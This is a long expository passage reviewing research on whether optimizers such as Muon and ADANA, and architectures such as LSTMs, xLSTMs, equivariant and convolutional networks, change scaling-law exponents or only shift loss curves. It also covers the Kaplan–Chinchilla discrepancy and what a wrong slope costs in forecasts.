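To check this, Lee and colleagues searched over 16 learning rates and 8 batch sizes. For both SGD and Adam, the lowest loss at each D fell with an exponent of 0.341. They then added Muon, SignGD and three optimizers between SGD and Adam. The exponents of the two parts varied widely, but twice the first plus the second was always about 1. In the theory, this relation fixes the tuned exponent at 1/3. Six of the seven optimizers came within 2.5% of that value. SignGD came that close only when they tuned the batch size as well.

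A developer who kept Adam's learning rate fixed while adding data would eventually see a slope near 0.08, while one who retuned it for each budget would see 0.34. An optimizer can therefore appear to have a worse exponent only because its settings were not adjusted with scale.

Changing the learning rate during a run had less effect on the exponent. The usual schedules lowered the loss by 30% to 60% but left the exponent within 0.03 of 1/3, as long as the highest rate stayed within 2.5 times the best constant rate. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives formulas for kernel regression that predict the loss curve and final loss of SGD under several schedules.

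The result disagrees with the kernel theory, in which a preconditioner can steepen the data exponent even after tuning. The softmax model has one layer, no weight decay and inputs that vary equally in every direction. But the tuned exponent stayed at 1/3 when Lee and colleagues gave the inputs a power-law spectrum. The model also matches language models imperfectly. Its best learning rate for Adam fell as D^(−0.25), or D^(−0.16) with a cosine schedule, while other researchers reported D^(−0.32) for language models.

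The data can still affect the exponent in this account. If few examples lie close to the boundary between two answers, the theory gives an exponent above 1/3. The increase would be the same for every optimizer in the class, so the data would determine the exponent they share.

### Fitting a separate law to each optimizer

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP and Scion (a variant of Muon) in more than 250 language model training runs. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. The researchers searched over learning rates at every size but took the other settings from the smallest models.

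They first fitted the three-term Chinchilla law to each optimizer separately. Sorted by the fitted floor, the results are:

| Optimizer | Floor E | Model exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Shampoo | 2.00 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| SOAP | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Muon | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Scion | 1.80 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The fitted model exponent ranges from 0.34 to 0.49 depending on the optimizer, and AdamW has the steepest slopes, the opposite of what the kernel theory predicts. But these differences may come from errors in the fitted floors. The floor is supposed to be the unpredictability of the text, which cannot depend on the optimizer, yet the five fitted floors differ, so at most one can be right. The exponents also rise with the floor, as we would expect if the floor estimates were off by different amounts.

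Volkova and colleagues refit the constants leaving out one run at a time, and found that the runs determine them only loosely. AdamW's prefactor A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The exponent changed along with the prefactor, so A/N^a_N stayed nearly the same over the measured sizes. As with the two Chinchilla fits, quite different constants describe the measured losses almost equally well.

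Their alternative is a law in which every optimizer has the same exponents:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^a_N + B/(ρ_D·D)^a_D + E

A, B, E and both exponents were fitted to the AdamW runs alone. Each of the other optimizers then had only two constants to fit, ρ_N and ρ_D, which measure how many times larger its model or dataset appears than with AdamW. On one family of models, Muon's ρ_D was 2.08, so it needed about half as many tokens as AdamW for the same data term. On another family, trained on different text, it was 1.41. The ρ_N values were all between 0.95 and 1.02.

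The values of ρ_N fit the kernel theory well, since they suggest that changing the optimizer affects how efficiently a network uses training tokens but not the limit set by its size. When Volkova and colleagues measured compute in wall-clock time instead of tokens, Muon's gain on the time axis almost disappeared (1.01), though its apparent gain in model size rose to 1.22. They note that such numbers depend heavily on hardware and code.

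The shared law predicted the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models from runs below 1 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits, which is a good reason to use it for forecasts. Volkova and colleagues assumed that the exponents are equal, but the improvement does not show this, because a law with fewer adjustable constants can extrapolate better even if it is slightly wrong. On the first family of models, the shared law also fitted the existing Muon runs much worse than Muon's own law did, with a reported error of 3.1 × 10^(−4) compared with 1.1 × 10^(−5).

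The paper's supporting theory implies that exponents differ between optimizers. For a simple quadratic loss, it gives a time exponent of ω for gradient descent, which equals the kernel theory's (a − 1)/b, and ω + 1 for accelerated gradient descent, a version with growing momentum. The paper reconciles this with shared exponents by assuming that an unknown transformation ρ_D, different for each optimizer, connects the theoretical loss to the measured one. This assumption is so flexible that it could explain away any difference in exponents.

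### Does Muon's advantage grow with scale?

A more sensitive test is to measure how much less compute a new optimizer needs to reach the same loss, and whether this speedup changes with scale. The speedup stays constant if the two optimizers differ only in their prefactors, and grows if the new one has a steeper slope.

The test is sensitive to small errors in loss because compute exponents are small. For language models, the exponent is about 0.05 when no loss floor is subtracted. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that at this exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. So if a tuning mistake raises the larger models' loss by half a percent, the measured speedup falls by about a tenth, which looks like a change in the exponent.

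*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fits compute exponents without a floor and finds nearly the same value, about 0.05, for AdamW, Muon and a new variant of Muon. To reach a chosen loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the variant. The choice of optimizer seems to change only the prefactor here, though exponents that both round to 0.05 could still differ enough to change the speedups substantially at larger scales.

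#### Conflicting measurements

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that many claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size and 1.1 times as fast at the largest.

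If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute rises about 85-fold across these sizes. A fall in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range corresponds to a compute exponent only about 5% lower, for example 0.047 instead of 0.050. No direct fit could detect a difference that small.

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the settings caused the shrinking gains. Few teams can afford to tune large models, so most carry over settings from small ones. Wen and colleagues did this too, tuning up to 520 million parameters and extrapolating to 1.2 billion, where the advantage almost vanished. Qiu and colleagues derived, for each optimizer, how the learning rate should change with a layer's width so that a single step changes the layer's output by a similar amount at every size. They also scaled weight decay in proportion to 1/width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were each about 1.4 times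 as fast as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without them, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

This is strong evidence that at least part of the decline came from the settings, although the two teams also used different text and tuning. Ferbach and colleagues still saw Muon's advantage shrink on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. They refitted the learning-rate rule for each optimizer but say they did not investigate Muon deeply. *Tune the Baseline First*, a 2026 paper on weight decay for Muon, finds that most of the gain from one proposed improvement came from a difference in tuning, and that the small remaining advantage grew with model size.

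The reported speedups stay flat or fall as compute grows, so none of these results looks like the effect in the kernel example. If a new optimizer raised the compute exponent from 0.20 to 0.25, an 85-fold increase in compute would triple the speedup. One reason for the difference may be that the baseline, AdamW, already does some preconditioning, unlike plain gradient descent. Ramani and Jain suggest that feature learning may itself even out the spectrum in larger networks, leaving less for a preconditioner to do.

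One study suggests that the optimizer affects the limit set by model size. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measures how many directions a transformer's feed-forward layers use as they get wider. For the rarest of three frequency ranges, this number grew as width to the power 0.80 or more under Muon, and at most 0.44 under AdamW, whatever the learning rate. Doubling the width would add at least 74% more usable directions with Muon and at most 36% with AdamW. If usable directions determined the loss, Muon would have a steeper model exponent, but Volkova and colleagues found almost no difference in that exponent between optimizers.

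#### Other yardsticks

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure training in steps or in time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on image-generating models of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss after the same number of steps at every size. But each Muon step takes longer, and over part of the training AdamW reached the same loss in less time.

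Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared language models pretrained with Muon to those pretrained with AdamW after both had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better, and this reversal came at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. So even if Muon kept its lead in pretraining loss at every scale, it would not necessarily produce the better fine-tuned model.

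### Momentum that grows with training

Optimizers also differ in how they use past gradients. With momentum, an optimizer follows a running average of recent gradients, and AdamW's average covers roughly the last ten steps throughout training. Ferbach and colleagues argue that averaging over so few steps cannot change the exponent, because in small-batch training the true gradient hardly changes over ten steps and the average only acts like a different learning rate.

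*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that momentum with a longer memory can give a steeper slope than SGD in a random-feature model with a power-law spectrum, when the momentum settings depend on the model's size. In simulations, Adam with ordinary settings had the same slope as SGD. Paquette and colleagues cite several other algorithms that provably reach steeper slopes by exploiting a power-law spectrum.

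ADANA, the method Ferbach and colleagues built for language models, averages over a fixed fraction of the run so far, so its memory grows as training continues. This long averaging also lets gradient noise build up, which makes training unstable without damping. They therefore multiply the momentum term by t^(1−κ), where t is the step number and κ is a constant. In the random-feature model, training diverges if κ is too small, and the slope is no better than SGD's if κ is 1 or more. The best κ is the reciprocal of the exponent with which the eigenvalues decay.

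In experiments on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on web text, ADANA's advantage over AdamW increased with model size when κ was 0.85, until AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute. When κ was 0.80 or below, the advantage shrank as the models grew. When κ was 1, ADANA performed about as well as AdamW with a similar weight-decay schedule.

This is the best evidence so far that an optimizer can change the slope on real text, but it is limited. Ferbach and colleagues extrapolated the learning rates for their largest models from smaller ones, for both AdamW and ADANA, so poorly extrapolated AdamW learning rates could produce the same pattern. Most of the runs used small batches of 32 sequences. In a smaller set of runs with 256 sequences per batch, ADANA's advantage also grew with scale, and ADANA eventually overtook Muon.

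The best κ seems to depend little on model size, which would make sense if it reflected a property of the text. If the random-feature theory applied, a κ of 0.85 would mean that the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1.18). Ferbach and colleagues also note that 0.85 is close to 0.88, one estimate of the exponent in Hilberg's hypothesis. They consider the two interpretations hard to reconcile and the explanation an open problem. If either is right, the data would determine the best momentum setting, and the scaling exponent would depend on whether the developer had chosen it.

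### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The best-known disagreement between scaling laws arose without a new optimizer. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best parameter count grows with compute C as C^0.73 (their raw fit gave 0.88), while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.5. With a hundred times more compute, the first rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the second makes it 10 times larger. The rest of the compute goes to extra training tokens.

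The gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents cannot be due only to the teams' different learning-rate schedules, which is the usual explanation. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reproduced the Chinchilla exponent without lowering the learning rate during training. That paper and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) both found that the learning rate had to be tuned, and both traced much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted compute.

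#### Counting parameters

Kaplan and colleagues left out the token embeddings, which hold most of the parameters in small models with large vocabularies. The models of Ferbach and colleagues show the size of the effect:

| Model | All parameters | Without embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 45.7 million | 7.1 million |
| Middle | 186 million | 96 million |
| Largest | 2.62 billion | 2.36 billion |

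Suppose the Chinchilla rule holds exactly when we count all parameters, so that the parameter count N grows in proportion to the number of training tokens, and as C^0.5 with training compute C. If we leave out the embeddings when counting both N and C, the same models appear to follow C^0.65 between the smallest and the middle one, and C^0.55 between the middle and the largest. Leaving out the embeddings can therefore produce a large share of the gap in exponents by itself, and more of it in smaller models.

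Whether embedding parameters are counted also affects exponents for the loss. From the middle model to the largest, the full parameter count rises 14-fold and the count without embeddings rises 24-fold. Losses that give a model exponent of 0.34 with the full count therefore give 0.28 when embeddings are left out.

#### Training settings that don't fit every run

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* identified warmup, the early phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, as another cause. A fixed warmup takes up a large part of a short run. For a given amount of compute, a larger model trains for fewer steps, so a long warmup hurts it more, and the best model at small budgets looks smaller than it should. This effect shrinks as compute grows, so the best size seems to grow too quickly. The paper's experiments roughly matched Kaplan's compute budget,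 about a thousand times larger than Pearce and Song's, and covered batch size as well as the learning rate.

A similar gap separates the two teams' compute exponents, which Pearce and Song give as 0.057 for Kaplan and 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. Part of this gap comes from the loss floor, which only Chinchilla's formula includes. When Pearce and Song fitted both formulas to the same runs, Chinchilla's fit better if they counted all the compute, and Kaplan's fit better if they left the embeddings out of the count.

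## What happens to exponents when the architecture changes

Changing the architecture can alter a scaling exponent in more ways than changing the optimizer can. The optimizer affects how a network reaches its final weights, while the architecture determines which functions those weights can express and how many parameters and operations each function takes. Early evidence suggested that architecture rarely changes the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered the error but left the exponent the same. Later comparisons, some with much more radical changes to the architecture, have given mixed results.

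### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and keep information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, scaled LSTMs and transformers on the same web text to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

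They trained one-layer LSTMs, modern transformers, and early-style transformers without four later improvements (to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule). The models had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. For each architecture, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths, on 5% of the usual number of tokens, and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They then took the lowest loss that each family reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law:

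| Model | Compute exponent | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |

To reach a test loss of 5.3 nats, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 4.4 nats it needs 29 times as much. The scaling exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so to match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of LSTM to transformer compute therefore grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

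The choice of floor has little effect on this comparison. When two architectures reach the same loss, a wrong floor multiplies both apparent slopes by the same factor, and the ratio of the compute they used can be calculated without a floor. The losses are also far above any plausible floor. Gundlach and colleagues tried floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and report that the exponents changed relatively little. When they fitted the floor separately for each family, every fitted value was close to 1.9.

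Other choices affect the ratios more. Both ratios come from the fitted lines, and Gundlach and colleagues got 5.9 instead of 7.9 when they compared individual training curves at 5.3 nats. By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, but the fitted line reaches 4.4 nats only near 10^18. The factor of 29 therefore appears to depend on extending the LSTM's line to about ten times the compute of its largest run.

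The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them were in its token table, which represents each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with 384 numbers. That left only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, the table took up less than half of the parameters. The LSTMs' training signal also reached back only 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the transformers. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had an even lower exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and that more tuning might steepen the curve.

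These uncertainties grow when the lines are extended to 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 operations. At that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and all the changes together account for a factor of 3,360. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, changes the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

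#### Changes that left the slope alone

In the same experiments, changes within the transformer family had much smaller effects. Switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent with momentum required 1.67 times as much compute but hardly changed the slope, although the gradient-descent runs were unstable and their curve bent slightly early on.

Tests that removed the four later improvements to the transformer one at a time implied a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but the fitted curves of the modern and early transformers differ by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such tests exaggerate each component's contribution because an old component fits badly into an otherwise modern model. The slopes of the two curves are 0.093 and 0.089. If the difference is real, the modern transformer's advantage grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, which is too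 little to notice at these sizes but would nearly double the advantage over six orders of magnitude.

#### A newer recurrent design

Evidence from xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, suggests that the LSTM's shallow slope does not come from compressing the past into a fixed-size memory. An xLSTM still has a fixed-size memory, but it can process text in parallel during training, and it alternates memory layers with feedforward layers as a transformer does.

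In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared xLSTMs with Llama-style transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, so the largest runs used several hundred thousand times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues' largest. Fitting a separate line for each ratio of tokens to parameters gave compute exponents of 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformers and 0.046 or 0.047 for the xLSTMs. The xLSTMs had lower loss at every level of compute.

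The advantage seems to come from operations that take less compute. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text, while the compute needed to update a fixed-size memory does not. Beck and colleagues found that the best models of both kinds fall close to a single line when loss is plotted against model size, so a parameter is about equally useful in either design. With the same compute, a developer can therefore train a larger xLSTM.

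This explanation also predicts a small difference in slope. With a fixed context length, attention takes a smaller share of compute as a transformer gets wider, so the xLSTM's saving should shrink too. The transformers' slightly higher exponents fit this. But Beck and colleagues subtracted no floor from the losses, and that alone makes the model with the lower loss look less steep. With a floor of 1.8, for example, a model at 2.45 nats would seem about 5% less steep than one at 2.50 even if their true exponents were equal. Beck and colleagues also developed xLSTM, though they trained both designs with the same recipe, and their transformers reproduced another group's result for how model size should grow with compute.

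Beck and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of related designs. Shen and colleagues found that other architectures whose computation grows only linearly with text length scaled about as well as transformers, and Poli and colleagues found that hybrids of the two types could do better than transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on mixture-of-experts models is less clear. They estimate from earlier work that the training gain is at most a factor of two. One study they cite found similar scaling with and without experts, but its results were noisy. They also note that newer rules for increasing the number of experts may produce gains that grow with scale.

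### Built-in symmetry

If we rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network guarantees this behaviour by design, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. Many researchers expected the guarantee to matter less as data and compute grow, because a large network can learn the symmetry.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar structure. The networks predicted where rigid objects would be at the next moment as they fell and collided in a simulation. Runs used 10^16 to 10^19 operations each and effectively unlimited data. The paper fitted the usual scaling law with a floor of zero, since the simulated physics has no randomness.

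| Exponent | Ordinary transformer | Equivariant transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Data | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Compute (95% interval) | 0.268 (0.213 to 0.284) | 0.236 (0.212 to 0.267) |

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary model's at every level of compute, and the two compute exponents are compatible, so symmetry lowered the loss without clearly changing the exponent. With an exponent near 0.25, the ordinary model would need about 16 times as much compute to halve its loss. The saving in training time may be smaller, because the researchers counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time.

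The ordinary and equivariant transformers have very different parameter and data exponents, and it seems to be a coincidence that these combine to give similar compute exponents. As a result, the optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.29 for the ordinary transformer and as C^0.68 for the equivariant one. If a developer scaled the equivariant model by the ordinary transformer's rule, it would be too small at large scale and its compute exponent would fall to about 0.10.

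Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar effect in language models. Using the original Chinchilla fit, they calculate the loss of models that follow Kaplan's advice on model size. These models get too little data at large scale, and the compute exponent falls from 0.154 towards 0.076. An architecture can thus appear to have a worse slope only because its developers split compute between model size and data using a rule that suited another architecture.

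#### Molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that architecture had a large effect on the slope. They trained four architectures on 34 million small molecules to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise calculate with computationally intensive quantum-mechanical methods. All four pass messages between nearby atoms, but they differ in how much geometric structure they build in.

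| Architecture | Built-in symmetry | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | none | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | features that rotate as vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | higher-order features that rotate with the molecule | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

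Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute with the plain network and less than 6 times as much with eSEN. Small runs can also give the wrong ranking for larger ones, since the fitted constants put eSEN behind GemNet-OC below about 12 × 10^15 operations and ahead of it above that. The slopes ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

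A wrong floor is unlikely to have produced this pattern. The floor was set to zero, and fits that left it free also gave values near zero. If the true floor were higher, setting it to zero would flatten the curves of the best models the most, so the real differences would be even larger.

The tuning is a greater concern. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned learning rates and batch sizes only at about one million parameters, and they chose the highest of the three learning rates they tried. They took eSEN's settings from earlier papers. They made the networks wider but not deeper, and the plain network had performed worse with added depth. The architectures also differ in ways other than symmetry. The best-controlled evidence is a test within eSEN, where raising the order of the rotating features from 2 to 4 made the compute curve steeper.

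#### Teaching the symmetry instead

A developer can also teach an ordinary network the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for wrong predictions on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The compute exponent stayed at about 0.14, but the curve moved to the right because each example now took six times as much compute to train on. In a separate test with 100 passes over 1% of the data, training on rotated copies kept the ordinary network from overfitting and restored its original slope, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute. On the rigid-body task, by contrast, data augmentation made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one if it trained for enough passes.

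The two studies may disagree about built-in symmetry because their tasks and baselines are very different. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a message-passing network as their plain baseline because the ordinary transformers they had wanted to include became unstable on molecules as the models grew. The tasks may also differ in what a network must learn to reach low loss. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network needs very little computation to represent free motion and gravity, but about as much ordinary computation as any other network to detect collisions. If so, symmetry helps with the part of the task that networks learn first but does little for the rest.

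The geometric theory cannot explain the result for molecules, because rotational symmetry removes only three dimensions, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out. A molecule with 20 atoms has 60 coordinates. Lowering d from 60 to 57 raises the predicted exponent, 4/d, by about 5%, but the measured parameter exponent nearly tripled.

### Convolution and shared weights

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input, which can double the data exponent for a synthetic language with a known grammar. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this result in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*.

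Each text in their language is generated by a tree. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols by one of m equally likely rules, each of those expands in the same way, and after four rounds the 16 symbols at the bottom are the text. The network predicts the last symbol from the first 15.

To predict well, a network has to learn which groups of tokens come from the same hidden symbol. It can identify them because they are correlated with the last token in the same way. The further apart two symbols are in the tree, the weaker their correlation, and each extra link between them means the network needs m times as much data to detect it. Using one more level of the tree adds two links, one up and one down, so it takes m^2 times as much data.

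A convolutional network can avoid part of this data requirement. It learns to recognize hidden symbols from the tokens near the end of the text, where the correlations are strongest, and because it shares weights, it can then recognize them everywhere. It then only needs to detect correlations between the last token and the hidden symbols, which are closer to it in the tree than the tokens they generate. Adding a level to the tree then multiplies the data needed by only m.

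If there are 16 possible symbols at each level and m is 4, each extra level cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 4. A transformer then needs 16 times as much data for each extra level, which gives a data exponent of 0.5, and a convolutional network needs 4 times as much, which gives an exponent of 1. In general, the convolutional network's exponent is twice the transformer's.

The measured learning curves of both architectures followed the predictions for several grammars. Cagnetta and colleagues trained the convolutional network with plain gradient descent and the transformer with Adam, so they also trained a transformer with plain gradient descent. Its curve was a shifted copy of the Adam curve, which rules out the optimizer as the cause of the difference between the architectures. They then tested a network that processed the same small groups of tokens as the convolutional one but had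 separate weights at each position. It learned as fast as the convolutional network for the first two levels and then slowed to the transformer's rate, so the convolutional network's advantage came from its shared weights.

The convolutional network had a large advantage, though. It had one layer for each level of the tree, and its filters covered exactly the pairs of symbols that the grammar produces. Phrases in natural language vary in length and can start anywhere, so no fixed filter would match them. The transformers were also simplified and had no feedforward layers.

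#### Two image networks

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah, 2026) covers much smaller models. It reports results for 90 image classifiers with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. As model size grew, the error rate of a plain convolutional network fell with an exponent of 0.156, compared with 0.106 for MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones. The spread across five random seeds was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference is highly statistically significant.

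The difference in exponents may come from comparing different size ranges, because both curves flatten as the models grow. The plain networks range from 22,000 parameters, where the curve is steepest, to 4.7 million. The MobileNetV2 models range from 214,000 to 19.8 million, where the error has almost stopped falling. Between about 0.3 and 5 million parameters, where the two families overlap, the published accuracies give an exponent of about 0.11 for the plain network and 0.12 to 0.13 for MobileNetV2, which reverses the ranking.

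All the models trained on the same 50,000 images for 200 passes. The largest plain network had a training loss near zero but still got a quarter of the test images wrong, so lack of data probably limited the larger models more than lack of parameters did. Alnemari and colleagues fitted the error rate instead of the loss, and warn that the two can scale very differently.

They explain the difference with a version of the spectral theory. The variances of the images fall with an exponent β of 1.45, and each architecture turns N parameters into N^γ usable directions, so the error should fall with an exponent of γ(β − 1). But they obtained γ by solving this formula for the measured exponents, so their explanation describes the difference without testing the theory.

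### Which changes tilted the curve

| Change | Task | Exponents before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | web text | compute, 0.067 to 0.093 | tilt, in small models |
| Early to modern transformer | web text | compute, 0.089 to 0.093 | mostly shift |
| Gradient descent to AdamW | web text | compute, nearly equal | shift |
| Transformer to xLSTM | web text | compute, about 0.048 to 0.047 | shift |
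| Ordinary to equivariant transformer | rigid bodies | compute, 0.27 to 0.24 | shift |
| Plain to equivariant message passing | molecules | compute, 0.14 to 0.40 | tilt |
| Penalty for breaking symmetry | molecules | compute, unchanged at about 0.14 | shift |
| Transformer to matched convolutional network | synthetic grammar | data, doubled | tilt |
| Plain convolutional network to MobileNetV2 | small images | parameters, 0.156 to 0.106 | unclear |

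Most of the table fits one reading, that a change shifts the curve if it saves the same share of parameters, data or compute at every loss, and tilts the curve if the saving grows as the loss falls. Operations that take less compute, as in xLSTM, give a roughly constant saving. In the synthetic grammar, shared weights save another factor of m in data at each level of the tree, so the saving compounds. The quantization model has the same structure, since its exponents change only if an architecture alters how quickly the resources needed to learn a skill grow as the skill gets rarer. Higher-order features may save more on the harder parts of a molecule's energy, but this is a guess, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say that a theory of their result is still missing.

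Only the analysis of the synthetic grammar predicted both that the curve's slope would change and by how much. Under the kernel theory, a change of architecture can change the slope, but the size of the change can be calculated only after the kernels have been measured. The language-statistics theory could treat the LSTM as a learner that fails its fast-learning condition, but it cannot predict from the designs that the LSTM would fail and xLSTM would not.

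Liu and Gore's rival account explains the results for recurrent networks somewhat better. An xLSTM plausibly has all the features the account requires, while a one-layer LSTM cannot reduce its error by averaging over layers. On this account, the LSTM's shallow slope would come from its lack of depth, not from recurrence. However, this explanation is after the fact, and the LSTMs and small transformers still had losses above 4 nats, where their predictions may be too flat for the account to apply. The force-field networks predict energies and forces instead of token probabilities, so their steeper slopes are not evidence for or against the account.

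## Whether forecasts can be trusted for unfamiliar recipes

A developer who has fitted a scaling law to a family of transformers may want to predict how well a new architecture or optimizer would do with a thousand times more data. Nobody has trained the new recipe at that scale, so the developer measures its prefactor in small runs and reuses the old exponent. This forecast is reasonable if four premises hold. The data must determine the exponent for some class of learners, the new recipe must belong to that class, small runs must be able to confirm that it does, and the quantity the developer cares about must follow the pretraining loss.

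AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces new recipes. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level prompt under human oversight.

### What a wrong slope costs

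If a forecast assumes a data exponent of 0.28 but the new recipe's true exponent is 0.33, then after a 1,000-fold increase in data, the reducible loss will be lower than forecast by a factor of 1.41. Reaching that loss with an exponent of 0.28 would take 3.4 times as much data.

| Increase in data | Reducible loss left, slope 0.28 | Reducible loss left, slope 0.33 | Extra data needed at the old slope to match |
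|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 52% | 47% | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 14% | 10% | 3.4 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.1% | 1.0% | 12 times |

A change in the prefactor is much easier to forecast than a change in the slope. If a recipe keeps the slope at 0.28 but lowers the prefactor by a factor of 1.41, it reduces loss as much as training on 3.4 times as much data would, at every scale. The developer can measure that multiple once, in small runs, and apply it to large ones.

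The same difference complicates estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers as compute budgets grow each year. The efficiency gain over an LSTM, whose slope is shallower, grows by about 63% a year even though the algorithm doesn't change. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who projected the 63% growth forward would predict gains that developers who already use transformers will not get.

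### When the exponent belongs to a pairing of data and learner

The data alone do not determine the exponent for every learner, since convolutional networks learned a synthetic language with twice the data exponent of transformers. Two 2026 papers instead treat the exponent as a property of the dataset and the learner together.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, start from the same picture as the quantization model, with patterns in place of skills. If pattern frequencies fall with rank k as k^(−α) and a learner has mastered every pattern up to rank k*, the reducible loss is proportional to k*^(−(α−1)). The exponent then depends on how quickly k* advances as the developer adds a resource:

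| Resource in short supply | k* grows as | Exponent | Value if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | N^γ | γ(α − 1) | 0.27 with γ = 0.53 |
| Data | D^(1/α) | (α − 1)/α | 0.33 |
| Training steps | t^(1/(αβ)) | (α − 1)/(αβ) | 0.16 with β = 2.03 |

Here γ measures how efficiently an architecture turns parameters into learned patterns, and β measures how strongly training favours common patterns over rare ones. The data exponent is the only one that depends on neither, because its derivation assumes unlimited parameters and training, so a pattern stays unlearned only if it is missing from the training set. If learning a pattern takes several occurrences instead of one, the prefactor changes but the exponent does not.

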